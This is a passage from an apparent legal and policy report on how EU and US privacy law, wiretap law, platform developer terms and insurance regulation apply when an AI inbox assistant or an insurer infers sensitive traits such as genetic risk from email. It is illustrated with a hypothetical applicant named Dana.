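A provider can remove most technical limits on its inbox assistant whenever it wants. Privacy law, wiretap law and contracts can hold a company to a limit even when it would rather infer the trait. They also apply before any insurer sets a price, so they could protect Dana even if she could not prove why her premium rose.

An assessor can ask the same four questions of each rule.

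| Rule | Does it cover an inferred trait? | Does the user's consent lift the protection? | Does it protect people who write to the user? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Yes, even if the inference is wrong | Yes, for the user's own data, if explicit | Yes | Authorities, individuals, sometimes competitors |
| California's privacy law | Yes, if it helps build a profile | Mostly works by opting out, not consent | On paper | The state |
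| Colorado's privacy law | Yes, for listed traits | Yes | On paper | The state |
| US federal wiretap law | No, it covers the reading | Yes | Rarely | Individuals and prosecutors |
| California's wiretap law | No, it covers the reading | Only if everyone in the conversation agrees | Yes | Individuals and prosecutors |
| Google's developer terms | Probably | Only for permitted uses | Only indirectly | Google |

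### When EU law treats a clue as health data

The GDPR forbids companies from processing special category data unless one of a few exceptions applies. The category covers ethnic origin, religion, health, genetic status, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation. It does not cover financial difficulty, so a series of payment reminders gets only the GDPR's ordinary protection.

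In August 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled that data can count as special category data because of what it reveals indirectly. The case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of the official's partner. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that this name could reveal the official's sexual orientation, which the Court held was enough to bring it into the category. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* says the ruling covers any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" about someone.

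Later rulings went further. A 2023 case against Meta, Facebook's owner, concerned records of people's visits to other websites, including health-related and religious ones. According to Baker McKenzie, the Court treated such records as sensitive whatever the company intended, and even if the information they revealed was wrong. The 2024 Lindenapotheke case concerned a pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court treated a buyer's name, address and order as health data, even though the medicine might be for somebody else. The advocate general advising the Court had thought that such orders allowed only hypothetical conclusions about the buyer's health.

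EU law can therefore protect a cue before any model infers anything from it. Dana's pharmacy receipts would probably count as health data even if she had collected the medicine for a neighbour. The conclusion "likely carrier" would probably count too, because the GDPR's preamble lists disease risk as an example of health information.

The Meta ruling also means that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it does so, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. This matters for mailboxes, most of which contain at least one sensitive item.

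It is less clear how weak a clue can be and still count as health data. A week's booking at a hotel beside a cancer hospital suggests something about a person's health, but only to someone who looks up the hotel's location. An assessor should check any argument about weak clues against the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) of 14 July, in which the Grand Chamber considered what counts as health data in a case about publishing the names of athletes banned for doping.

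### Consent and the people who wrote the emails

A user can lift the ban for their own data by giving explicit consent for a specific purpose, and can withdraw that consent later. Consent given for help planning a trip would not cover keeping a lasting record of the user's diagnoses or producing a risk score for an insurer.

But Dana cannot consent for her mother. If her mother writes that she carries the gene variant, the email contains her mother's health data. Google relies on legitimate interests to process data about users' correspondents. That legal basis can be enough for ordinary data, but it is not one of the exceptions for special category data, which includes health data.

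Taken literally, this would make it hard to run any email service in the EU, because people often write about their illnesses. The GDPR's exemption for household activities protects Dana when she asks for a summary of her mother's email. It does not protect the company that supplies the means of producing the summary, even if the company argues that it only handles the mail on Dana's behalf and that the GDPR does not apply to private correspondence.

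The Court has also become less willing to let companies leave responsibility for sensitive data to their users. Mondaq describes a Grand Chamber ruling in a Romanian case that gives online marketplaces duties of their own when users' adverts contain such data. The comparison is loose, because an assistant that summarises an email doesn't publish it, but a provider would be unwise to assume that only the user is responsible.

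A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, forbids outsiders from intercepting or monitoring messages without the consent of "the users concerned", who arguably include the sender.

Dana's mother could complain to a data protection authority, which can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. She could also sue for compensation, but she may not know that Dana uses an assistant. A competitor of the company may be better placed to notice a breach. In the Lindenapotheke case, a rival pharmacist sued, and the Court held that national law may allow competitors to bring such claims.

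### The Digital Omnibus is not yet law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital rules. A leaked draft would have limited special protection for most sensitive traits to data that reveals them directly, which would have undone much of the 2022 ruling. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* that the Commission dropped the idea before publication.

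The EU member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the GDPR's definition of personal data. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which Parliament, the member states and the Commission will negotiate. The GDPR's rules on sensitive data therefore still apply in December 2026.

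Two of the proposed changes would affect inbox assistants. One would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. noyb's *AI* (2026), from a privacy campaign group, argues that this would make such processing lawful almost automatically, even for people who were never a company's customers. That group includes people who email a Gemini user. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from a German trade site, is less critical, noting that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, who would keep a right to object. But senders can only object to processing they know about.

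The other change is an exception for special category data. A Council of the EU paper describes it as covering cases where a company does not aim to process such data but some remains anyway. Under the member states' version, a company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if it could not, keep it out of the AI's outputs and away from third parties.

This exception suits a company that trains a model on web pages and finds a few medical records among them, but not an assistant whose user asks for the date of a scan, since the answer is itself health data. The assistant's provider would still need that user's explicit consent. The exception might cover the mother's email, but only if the assistant kept her diagnosis out of its answers.

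### How California and Colorado treat inferences

California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information if a company draws them from other personal information to create a profile of someone. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people who ask a company for their data are entitled to its inferences about them too, including those based on public information. Dana could use this right to find out whether a company had labelled her a likely carrier, though the law exempts some kinds of data and companies.

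The rule covers an inference only if it is part of a profile. The attorney general gave the example of a business that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel, which is an inference but not part of a profile. Similarly, an assistant that infers a taste for seafood, suggests one restaurant and does not store the inference might fall outside the rule. It would probably be covered if it added the taste to a memory summary.

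California also treats the contents of email as sensitive, unless the company was the intended recipient. Residents can tell a company to use sensitive data only to provide what they asked for and for a few other permitted purposes. The company doesn't need permission before using the data more widely, so someone who never finds the setting to limit its use gets little from this protection.

Colorado goes further by regulating "sensitive data inferences", which are conclusions that indicate someone's ethnic origin, religion, health condition, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. Jennifer Dickey, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives the example of inferring someone's religion from location data that shows a visit to a mosque. A company generally needs consent to make such an inference, unless the purpose is obvious from the context and the company deletes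 the inference within 24 hours, shares it with nobody and uses it only for that purpose.

An assistant with a lasting memory could not use that exception. Even with Colorado's longer list, Dana's lawyers might have to argue about whether carrying a gene variant is a "health condition", because many carriers never become ill. Colorado's law also excludes people acting as employees or job applicants, whereas California's covers them.

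Dickey's main concern is people who have never dealt with the company, because it can't notify people or ask for their consent if it can't identify them. Email reduces this problem for senders, whose names and addresses are on their messages. The problem remains for people who are only mentioned in a message, such as the pregnant sister-in-law in the PRIVA-SEE study.

Neither state lets individuals sue under these laws over an improper inference. The attorney general and a privacy agency enforce the rules in California, and the attorney general and district attorneys enforce them in Colorado.

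### When reading email counts as wiretapping

Wiretap laws protect a message from outsiders, whether it contains a joke or a diagnosis. They do not regulate what a company infers from a message it obtained lawfully, but they can prevent inferences by barring the company from reading an email at all.

The US Wiretap Act forbids intercepting the contents of electronic messages, but interception is normally legal if one party consents. If Dana lets an assistant read her email, including messages from her mother, her mother usually has no federal claim.

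California requires the consent of everyone in the conversation, so Dana's permission is not enough there. People can sue for $5,000 per violation, which explains why so many of these cases are in California. Whether the claim succeeds still depends on when the assistant reads the message and whose tool the assistant is.

Courts generally limit interception to messages still in transit. An assistant that searches mail from three years ago is reading stored messages, which fall under a different federal law, the Stored Communications Act. That law lets the user authorise access and largely exempts the email provider. An assistant that summarises each message as it arrives comes closer to interception.

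The timing can look arbitrary, because a few seconds' delay makes no difference to the recipient's privacy. In an earlier dispute over ads in Gmail, Google offered in 2016 to stop scanning messages for advertising before they reached the inbox, but the settlement would have let it scan them afterwards. The judge rejected the settlement.

The second hurdle is that a person cannot eavesdrop on their own conversation. If the assistant is just an extension of the user, like a tape recorder, no outsider is listening. Some California judges instead ask whether the AI's supplier could use the data for its own benefit. In *Ambriz v. Google* (February 2025), a judge applied this test and let a case over Google's AI voice products proceed (Goodwin, 2025). Another judge did the same for a system that takes pizza orders by phone (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against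 AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025).

Google trains its models on summaries and inferences that Gemini produces from email. This makes it easier to argue that Google is an outsider under the capability test. A provider that gave up by contract any right to use the data for its own purposes would have a better defence.

How the company uses the message can also matter. Federal law exempts an email provider's ordinary business, but Robertson reported in *Angry email users can take Google to court for keyword scanning* that a judge refused to dismiss a case over Gmail's ad scanning in 2013. The judge reasoned that delivering email does not require reading it for ads. According to Holland & Knight (2026), an Illinois court made a similar distinction in January 2026, when it dismissed a wiretap claim but set apart cases where a company uses intercepted content to target ads. Google's decision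 to let some email influence ads could therefore weaken its position, at least for messages it reads on arrival.

The parties often dispute whether users consented. In June 2026, a California judge allowed wiretap claims over data collection in Google's Chrome browser to proceed because Google had not yet shown that users had agreed to the collection, according to Mealey's *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026).

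### The lawsuit over Gemini in Gmail

*Thele v. Google* is the case that comes closest to involving an inbox assistant. Two users alleged that around 10 October 2025 Google switched on Gemini's "smart features" for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts, after previously requiring people to opt in (National Law Review, *SILENT SWITCH?*, 2025). The case does not cover the separate Personal Intelligence connection, which is off by default.

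Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 because the users had not shown any concrete harm, which a plaintiff must show to sue in a US federal court. According to Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, the users had listed financial, medical and employment information that Gemini "could have" gleaned, but not what it had accessed or used. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) called the dismissal a win for Google, but the judge did not decide whether Gemini's reading of messages was lawful.

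The judge also refused to consider an order against Google, partly because users could turn the feature off. That reasoning would not apply to Dana's mother, who cannot change the settings in Dana's account.

MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) notes that the judge gave the users leave to amend their complaint, so the dismissal did not prevent them from trying again. An assessor should check the court's docket before treating the case as closed. A stronger complaint would need evidence of what Gemini did with particular messages. A test with invented emails could supply some of that evidence.

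### What Google's terms forbid outside developers

Contracts can fill some of the gaps these laws leave. Google's policy for outside developers covers apps that use data from Gmail, Drive, Chat and other Workspace services, including through the Model Context Protocol. A developer may use the data only to provide or improve an approved feature that is "visible and prominent" in the app. The approved uses for Gmail are email programs, backups, productivity tools, and reports that benefit the user, such as parcel tracking.

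Google then bans all other uses and transfers, "including" four that it names. Developers may not:

- sell or pass the data to advertising platforms, data brokers or other information resellers
- use it for ads
- use it "to determine credit-worthiness or for lending purposes"
- use it to train AI models, other than a model personalised for that user.

The list does not name insurance, employment or housing, but "including" makes its four items examples, so the general limit on purpose still applies to uses such as pricing insurance by people's Gmail data. A newsletter-cleaning app that quietly sent an insurer a risk score for Dana would break that limit, because scoring her is not a visible feature of the app.

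An app whose visible purpose is insurance is a harder case. Suppose the app offers to get Dana a quote using proof of earlier cover from her inbox. She agrees, and the quote is the most prominent thing on the screen. The developer could argue that sending her data to an insurer is part of the feature she asked for. Google could reply that quoting for insurance is not an approved use of Gmail. The wording of the rules leaves room for the developer's argument, whereas a lender would face a ban that names lending.

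It is also unclear whether the limits cover inferences. Google applies them to data "derived from" the permissions an app receives, which could mean the emails alone or also conclusions drawn from them. Google's *Data Portability API user data and developer policy*, which covers another way of exporting data, expressly includes data derived from the raw data, even after a developer has anonymised it. But it does not name creditworthiness or lending. An assessor therefore has to find out which permission an app uses before deciding which terms apply.

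Meta's terms for developers who use data from Facebook and its other platforms do not concern email, but they are a useful contrast. They forbid using the data to decide whether people are eligible for housing, employment, insurance or credit, among other things. This leaves less to argue about because the clause focuses on the decision. Google could add a similar clause to its own policy without affecting apps that sort mail or track parcels. For an assistant connected to Outlook, the assessor has to make the same comparison with Microsoft's terms.

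Google's developer rules don't bind Google, whose own use of email is subject to its privacy policy and the law. They don't bind Dana either if she downloads her messages and sends them to an insurer herself. Google can cut off a developer who breaks the rules, but Dana probably can't enforce them, because they are part of a contract between two companies. They may still help her indirectly, because they require developers to declare publicly that they comply. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a false declaration as deception, much as it did with Unroll.me's assurances about personal emails.

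### Does withholding information prevent discrimination?

All these rules restrict what a company may read, infer or pass on. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone (2019) argues for using such restrictions against discrimination. Ordinary discrimination law judges a decision after it is made. If the decision-maker never gets the information, it cannot base the decision on it, and nobody has to prove its motive.

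Cofone lists three situations in which withholding information helps. People may keep a prejudice whatever else they learn, the available information may be a skewed sample, or society may not want a fact to count even if it is useful. Dana's genes are an example of the third. Withholding information also seems well suited to algorithms, because a programmer can exclude a column of data from a model, while a landlord cannot forget what an applicant looks like.

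The main objection is that the model will use another proxy when one is removed, a problem Cofone calls the "endless line of proxies". After Amazon set an experimental hiring model to ignore words that denoted sex, the model still inferred sex from other words in the résumés. Removing one cue achieves little when there are many that are each slightly informative, as there may be. In the earlier example, three cues raised the probability of an illness from 1 to 56 per cent, and removing one of them would still leave it at about 20 per cent.

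Removing every proxy would also discard useful information. Education, for example, may be a clue to race, but it also predicts job performance. Cofone largely accepts these objections for algorithms, and proposes altering the data that models learn from instead of only blocking parts of it.

Who is right depends on what else the decision-maker knows. Dana's surname and address reveal almost nothing about her genes. If her insurer gets nothing from her mailbox and has no other source for the same clues, everyone in the earlier example pays 140, which is the discrimination-free price. The insurer arrives at it without collecting any genetic results.

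Blocking only the clinic reminder would do much less. Suppose the insurer still gets the pharmacy receipts, a tenth of applicants have them, and half of those applicants are carriers. People with receipts would then pay 300 and everyone else about 122, so the surcharge would fall only from 311 to 178. A restriction on mailbox data therefore works best when it covers the whole mailbox and any scores or summaries based on it.

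The objection is much stronger for race or sex. A lender that never sees an applicant's email still has their name, address and job history, so blocking access to email removes only some of the proxies. For these traits, the lender has to test the model and correct it.

Withholding information can increase discrimination when people fall back on stereotypes. Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 invented job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after "ban the box" laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Among employers that had asked, white applicants got 7 per cent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 per cent more after it. Some employers had apparently begun to use race to guess whether applicants had a criminal record.

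The opposite policy, giving decision-makers more information so that they rely less on group averages, can reveal the traits of people who disclose nothing. In Dana's example, the 20 people with a clinic reminder who are not carriers could avoid the price of 420 by showing a negative test, if the law let the insurer consider it. Once all 20 had done so, the insurer could assume that anyone else with a reminder was a carrier, and charge them 500.

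## Applying insurance rules to inferred traits

Landlords rarely have a sound business reason to care about an applicant's religion, but insurers sort people by how much they are likely to cost, and many protected traits predict that. Women live longer than men on average, disabled people may need more medical care, and carriers of some gene variants are more likely to die young. An insurer that infers such a trait can set more accurate prices.

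US insurance law largely accepts this. States forbid "unfair discrimination", but in insurance the phrase traditionally means charging different prices to people with the same expected costs. As Prince and Schwarcz point out, a factor can pass this test just by predicting claims. Dana's clinic reminder would pass because people with such reminders cost her insurer an average of 420 a year, which is what it charges them.

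People harmed by a proxy usually can't bring disparate impact claims either. According to Prince and Schwarcz, state insurance laws do not recognise them, and the federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) expressly excludes them.

### The case for pricing by risk

Someone who costs an insurer 100 a year and pays 140 is giving 40 to other customers, whether or not those customers need it more. For example, a healthy cleaner may be subsidising a banker with a gene variant that raises the risk of disease. If society wants to help people with such variants, it can do so through taxes, which depend on income.

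Low-risk customers can also leave, which raises the price for those who stay. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose Dana's insurer charges all 1,000 applicants 140, and 300 of the 900 non-carriers decide that cover isn't worth the price. The remaining 700 people cost 157 each on average, so the insurer has to raise the price. If another 300 non-carriers then leave, the average rises to 200. Most of the low-risk people are now uninsured, and the carriers, whom the rule was meant to help, pay 200 instead of 140.

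Life insurance is especially exposed because customers choose how much to buy. If each carrier knew their status and bought three times the usual cover, the price per unit of cover would have to rise from 140 to 200, even if no customers left.

Some evidence suggests that people change their insurance when they learn they are at higher risk. Zick and colleagues (2005) followed 148 people with a family history of Alzheimer's disease, some of whom learned whether they carried a gene variant that raises the risk. Those who learned they carried it were nearly six times as likely to change their long-term care insurance as those who were not told their result. But the study was small, and it found no significant effect on life insurance.

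### The case for sharing risk

People don't choose their genes, and they can't insure themselves before birth against inheriting a harmful variant. If they had to agree on a rule without knowing which genes they would get, many would accept a slightly higher price to avoid the risk of a very high one. On this view, the 40 that a non-carrier pays is a premium for insurance against having been a carrier.

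More accurate prediction also undermines the purpose of insurance. An insurer that could foresee every claim would charge each customer in advance for their own claims, so customers would no longer be insured against those losses.

Pricing insurance by health can also deter people from looking after themselves. Someone who learns that they carry a BRCA1 variant can have more frequent scans, or surgery that greatly reduces the risk of cancer. But they may not take the test if an insurer could deny them life insurance because of the result. Inference from email would make this worse, because an appointment reminder or a pharmacy receipt might be enough to raise the price. People who wanted to avoid higher premiums would then have to avoid the clinic, or at least its emails, and some would die of cancers that doctors could have prevented.

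Which side has the better case depends on the type of insurance. Adverse selection is less of a problem when cover is compulsory, because customers can't easily leave, and when a trait is rare, because few customers can exploit it. It also requires customers to know something the insurer doesn't. Dana knows her family history, but if she has never taken a test, she doesn't know whether she is a carrier. An insurer that infers the answer from her email may know more about her genes than she does, and it can't justify that by saying it only wants to know what she knows.

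As a compromise, a 2018 code agreed between the UK government and the insurance industry lets insurers ask for the result of a predictive genetic test only if the test is for Huntington's disease and the applicant wants more than £500,000 of life cover. This removes most people's insurance-related reason to avoid testing, and limits how much life cover someone who tests positive for Huntington's can buy without disclosing it.

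### Protection in four kinds of US insurance

The same fact about Dana can be forbidden to one insurer and available to another.

| Type of insurance | Can insurers price by health? | Can they use genetic results? | Can they price by sex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health (most individual and small-group plans) | No, apart from tobacco use | No | No |
| Life | Yes | Often, but state laws vary | Usually |
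| Disability income | Yes | Often, but state laws vary | Usually |
| Car | Rarely relevant | Rarely relevant | Depends on the state |

**Health insurance** has the strongest protection. The Affordable Care Act (ACA) lets insurers base premiums only on how many people the plan covers, where they live, their age and whether they use tobacco. GINA also forbids health insurers to use genetic information. A health insurer that received Dana's pharmacy receipts could not lawfully raise her premium because of them, but it could still try to avoid people like her through its marketing or its choice of benefits. Prince and Schwarcz cite a report that one insurer used a square-dancing event to attract healthy older people. The ACA restricts marketing that discourages sick people from joining, but some short-term plans are outside its rules and can ask about existing illnesses.

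Federal law requires health insurers to ignore a BRCA1 result but doesn't require the same of life insurers, so an applicant may have to disclose the result when applying for life insurance. But a 2020 Florida law bars life insurers from using genetic test results or considering a person's "decisions or actions relating to genetic testing". That wording could cover a clinic reminder, though probably not a pharmacy receipt.

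**Disability insurance**, which replaces income when someone is too ill to work, has much the same gap. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally lets insurers assess risk in ways consistent with state law, as long as they don't use this permission to evade the Act. An applicant with a chronic illness may therefore have strong rights against an employer but few against a disability insurer.

**Car insurance** rules vary by state. California has barred car insurers from using sex to set prices since 2019. It also bars them from using credit scores, as do Hawaii and Massachusetts. An insurer with access to people's email could get around a narrow ban on credit scores by counting payment reminders instead. California avoids this problem by allowing only factors that the law or the state's insurance commissioner has approved.

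### Sex in the EU and genes in Canada

The EU limits insurers' use of sex more than most of the US does. A 2004 directive required equal treatment of men and women in insurance, but let member states make exceptions where sex was a decisive factor in assessing risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exception, and in 2011 the CJEU struck it down because an exception with no time limit worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to offer men and women the same premiums and benefits on new individual contracts, even if one sex costs more to insure.

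The ruling did not settle how insurers should treat proxies for sex. In its guidelines, the European Commission said insurers could use factors correlated with sex if they were "true risk factors in their own right". A car insurer could charge more for powerful engines, even though men were more likely to drive them, but could not use a driver's height or weight as a stand-in for sex. To apply this distinction, someone has to work out why a factor predicts claims, which is the purpose of refitting a model with the trait included.

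Insurers may have found other stand-ins. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, compared British car insurance quotes before and after the change. He found signs that insurers had begun to charge young drivers more if they worked in jobs held mostly by men and less if they worked in jobs held mostly by women.

Canada restricts the use of genetic test results in all kinds of insurance. Its Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a crime to require someone to take a genetic test or disclose a result as a condition of a contract. A company also can't refuse to deal with someone for withholding a result, and it needs the person's written consent to use one. Offenders face fines of up to 1 million Canadian dollars, up to five years in prison, or both. The Supreme Court upheld the law five to four in 2020.

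The Canadian law is severe but narrow. Its protection depends on the source of the information rather than what it reveals. The law defines a genetic test as one that analyses DNA, RNA or chromosomes, so insurers can still ask whether an applicant's mother had breast cancer.

### Colorado's law on outside data

Colorado was the first US state to regulate in detail how insurers use outside data and algorithms. Its law, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* in the Colorado Revised Statutes (2021), covers data that supplements traditional underwriting or indicates a person's lifestyle. Its examples include credit scores, social media habits, locations and purchasing habits. The law applies to marketing and claims as well as pricing, so it could cover an insurer that used an audience label to choose who sees its ads.

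An insurer discriminates unfairly under this law if its use of the data meets three conditions:

1. The data, or a model that uses it, correlates with a listed trait. The traits are race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression.
2. The use results in a "disproportionately negative outcome" for people with that trait.
3. That outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs.

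Intent is irrelevant, which makes the law much broader than a ban on asking about race. But much depends on the third condition, and the law doesn't define "reasonable". Suppose people who buy a certain product cost an insurer 30 per cent more than others, only because many of them are disabled. If the insurer charges them 30 per cent more, it can argue that the price is lawful because it matches their costs. If it charges them 50 per cent more, the price exceeds their costs and is harder to defend. On this reading, the law prevents overcharging but allows an accurate proxy. The state could instead argue that a correlation isn't reasonable if it exists only because of the protected trait.

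The law doesn't bar life and disability insurers from using medical or family history that is directly related to a person's risk of illness or death. They don't have to test this information unless they feed it into a model that also uses outside data. No insurer has to ask applicants about their race, religion or other listed traits.

The details are in regulations, the first of which took effect in November 2023 and applied to life insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended it to car and health insurers from 15 October 2025. Insurers that use outside data must keep an inventory of their data and models, monitor how the models perform, and put the board or one of its committees in charge of oversight. They remain responsible for what they buy from other companies. Scores based on outside data also count as outside data, so the rules would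 still cover "likely carrier" if a data broker sold it as a score.

The law lists many other traits, but the regulation requires insurers to look for discrimination only by race. The regulation also requires them to correct discrimination they detect through testing that the Division requires, but the Division has not yet adopted rules on how to test.

### The test that Colorado has not yet required

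A 2023 draft from Colorado's insurance regulator would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums by race. Insurers would have had to investigate further if approval rates differed by at least five percentage points or premiums by at least 5 per cent. The testing standards were still under consideration in September 2025, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025), which links to both the regulator's draft and one from the life insurance industry.

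The Division has repeatedly postponed the duty to report test results. In October 2024 it told life insurers to leave them out of that year's report. A year later, its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) extended this instruction to the reports due in December 2025, but said the Division expected results in later reports. The Division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the new version excuses life, car and health insurers from describing their tests until the Division adopts testing rules for their type of insurance.

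The other duties still apply. Life insurers report on their compliance every December and the other insurers every July, and an officer has to sign each report. An insurer that breaks the rules can face fines, an order to stop or the loss of its licence. But for now, an insurer can comply with the reporting rules without showing the state any evidence that its model does not discriminate.

The public can't easily check this either. The law keeps the documents insurers give the Division confidential and bars their use in private lawsuits. Unless the insurer agrees, the Division may publish only aggregated or anonymised data.

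Colorado also replaced its general AI law in May 2026. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the new law's compliance deadline. An assessor should check how the new law treats insurers already covered by the insurance rules.

### New York's three steps

New York has no equivalent statute, but on 11 July 2024 its financial regulator issued a circular letter explaining what it expects of insurers that use AI systems or external consumer data in underwriting and pricing. Hinshaw's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the letter as guidance that signals the regulator's enforcement priorities. The letter explains how the regulator interprets existing law, so an insurer that ignores it risks an investigation.

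Insurers have to document an assessment in three steps, as Alston & Bird (2024) explain:

1. The insurer checks whether its use of the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, or on people who are otherwise in a similar situation. If it finds none, it can stop.
2. If it finds such an effect, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Without one, it has to change what it does.
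3. If it has an explanation, it still has to search for a less discriminatory factor or method that would meet its business needs, and use it if it finds one.

The third step is stricter than the usual insurance standard because an insurer can't justify a factor just by showing that it predicts claims. New York's guidance already expects insurers to test their models. Colorado has a stronger law but is still deciding how insurers should test them.

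Under the letter, insurers should also show that their data and models are actuarially valid, according to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024). When an insurer rejects someone or charges them more, it should tell them what information it relied on and where that information came from. This disclosure would help someone like Dana more than most of the other duties, because it could reveal that the insurer had used pharmacy purchases to set a quote.

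The first step is the weak point for inferred traits. Under the letter, insurers should test for traits they have data on or can reasonably estimate. Such estimates can work for race, but rarely for genetic status or illness. An insurer could therefore follow the letter carefully and never test for the trait that a mailbox is most likely to reveal.

### The model bulletin and new proposals

Most other states that have acted use a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the state regulators, published it in December 2023. Twenty-three states and Washington, D.C. had adopted it by early 2026, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

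The bulletin tells insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, including those they buy from others. It encourages them to test for errors and bias, and warns that regulators may ask for the records. But it adds no new protected traits and sets no limit on the size of price gaps. It says existing law applies to decisions made with AI, so the traditional meaning of unfair discrimination still holds. In most of these states, an accurate proxy that complied with the old rules would also comply with the bulletin.

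Regulators are working out how to inspect what insurers do. Twelve states began testing a common set of questions for insurers in 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reported in August that AI governance was becoming part of insurers' regular examinations. The NAIC is extending the trial to cover more machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. How much this achieves will depend on what examiners ask. Dana's reminder could pass both tests in an older NAIC handbook, which tells examiners to look for obvious proxies and then to ask whether the factor is demonstrably related to losses and doesn't duplicate another factor.

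In November 2026, California's insurance department asked insurers how they use AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). In early December, Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported a proposal that would require insurers to test their AI on an ongoing basis and be able to halt its unauthorised actions. An assessor should check whether the final Connecticut text requires tests for discrimination or only for errors, and which traits it covers.

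### Five remedies and what they cost

Prince and Schwarcz propose five ways to limit proxy discrimination. Two of them, allowing only approved factors and collecting more data, are alternatives to each other, but a regulator could combine either with any of the other three.

| Remedy | Do insurance rules already use it? | Main cost | Would it help Dana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only approved factors | Yes, for US health plans and California car insurance | Less accurate prices | Yes, if the list excludes mailbox data |
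| Collect more data | Not as a general duty | Loss of privacy | Probably not |
| Disclose effects on protected groups | Only partly | Privacy risks in small groups | Only indirectly |
| Control for the trait | Not as a general duty | The insurer needs data on the trait | Yes, her price would fall to 140 |
| Require a plausible causal link | Partly, in New York | Explanations that are hard to check | Only if the link can't run through her genes |

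**Approved factors.** Most discrimination law lets a company use anything that is not forbidden. The ACA and California's Proposition 103 instead bar insurers from using any factor that has not been approved. Under Proposition 103, car insurers can use a person's driving record, mileage and years of experience, plus any factor the commissioner approves because it has a substantial relationship to losses. This approach suits AI inference because the regulator doesn't have to predict every proxy. Dana's insurer could not use her reminder, her receipts or a score based on them unless the regulator had approved them.

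A list of approved factors can still include proxies. California's has included marital status, which could be a proxy for other traits. Insurers limited to a list also lose accuracy, and a few very expensive customers can raise the price for everyone. Prince and Schwarcz cite a teenager in Iowa whose treatment cost an insurer $1 million a month. They call this remedy one of the most effective, but perhaps the least likely to work, because it changes so much. Health and car insurance were meant to be compulsory, which limits adverse selection. A life insurer with a short list of factors would have less protection against customers who know they are ill.

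One remedy is to collect more data. Car insurers already collect data on braking, which can replace sex as a clue to careful driving, but they do so for commercial reasons, not because the rules described here require it. In Dana's case the remedy could backfire, because more data about her family or medicines would help the insurer identify carriers. It could also fail for traits like race. Prince and Schwarcz warn that an AI given more data to predict whether someone has been in prison might get better at inferring their race and using that.

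**Disclosure.** US mortgage lenders have to publish data on applicants' race, sex and income, which has helped researchers find discrimination. No equivalent rule covers the life insurance that Dana wants. Colorado's reports go only to the regulator, and they don't yet have to include test results. Publishing results for small groups could expose individuals, especially if the trait is genetic. Disclosure wouldn't lower anyone's premium by itself, but it would help regulators and lawyers decide what to investigate.

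**Controlling for the trait.** Pope and Sydnor use this method to remove proxy effects. It requires data, and Prince and Schwarcz point out that an insurer also has to measure the trait openly, whereas proxy discrimination usually happens out of sight. Customers might find it demeaning to be asked about their genes or ethnicity, even if the answer could not affect their price.

**A plausible causal link.** New York's regulator warned life insurers in 2019 that they could break the law by using outside data with no demonstrable causal link to mortality. In the 2024 letter, the regulator asks for a clear, statistically significant and rational relationship between a factor and the risk, which an insurer may be able to show without proving a cause. Prince and Schwarcz limit the requirement of a plausible causal link to the most important factors, because some models use as many as 70,000. But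 a model that reads photographs or emails may produce a score without identifying any factors.

The rule also has to specify what counts as an explanation. Dana's insurer could say that people visit genetics clinics because cancer runs in their family, and that such people die younger on average. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the trait the insurer has to ignore. A useful rule would require an explanation that still holds when the trait is left out.

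### Dana's claim in Colorado and Canada

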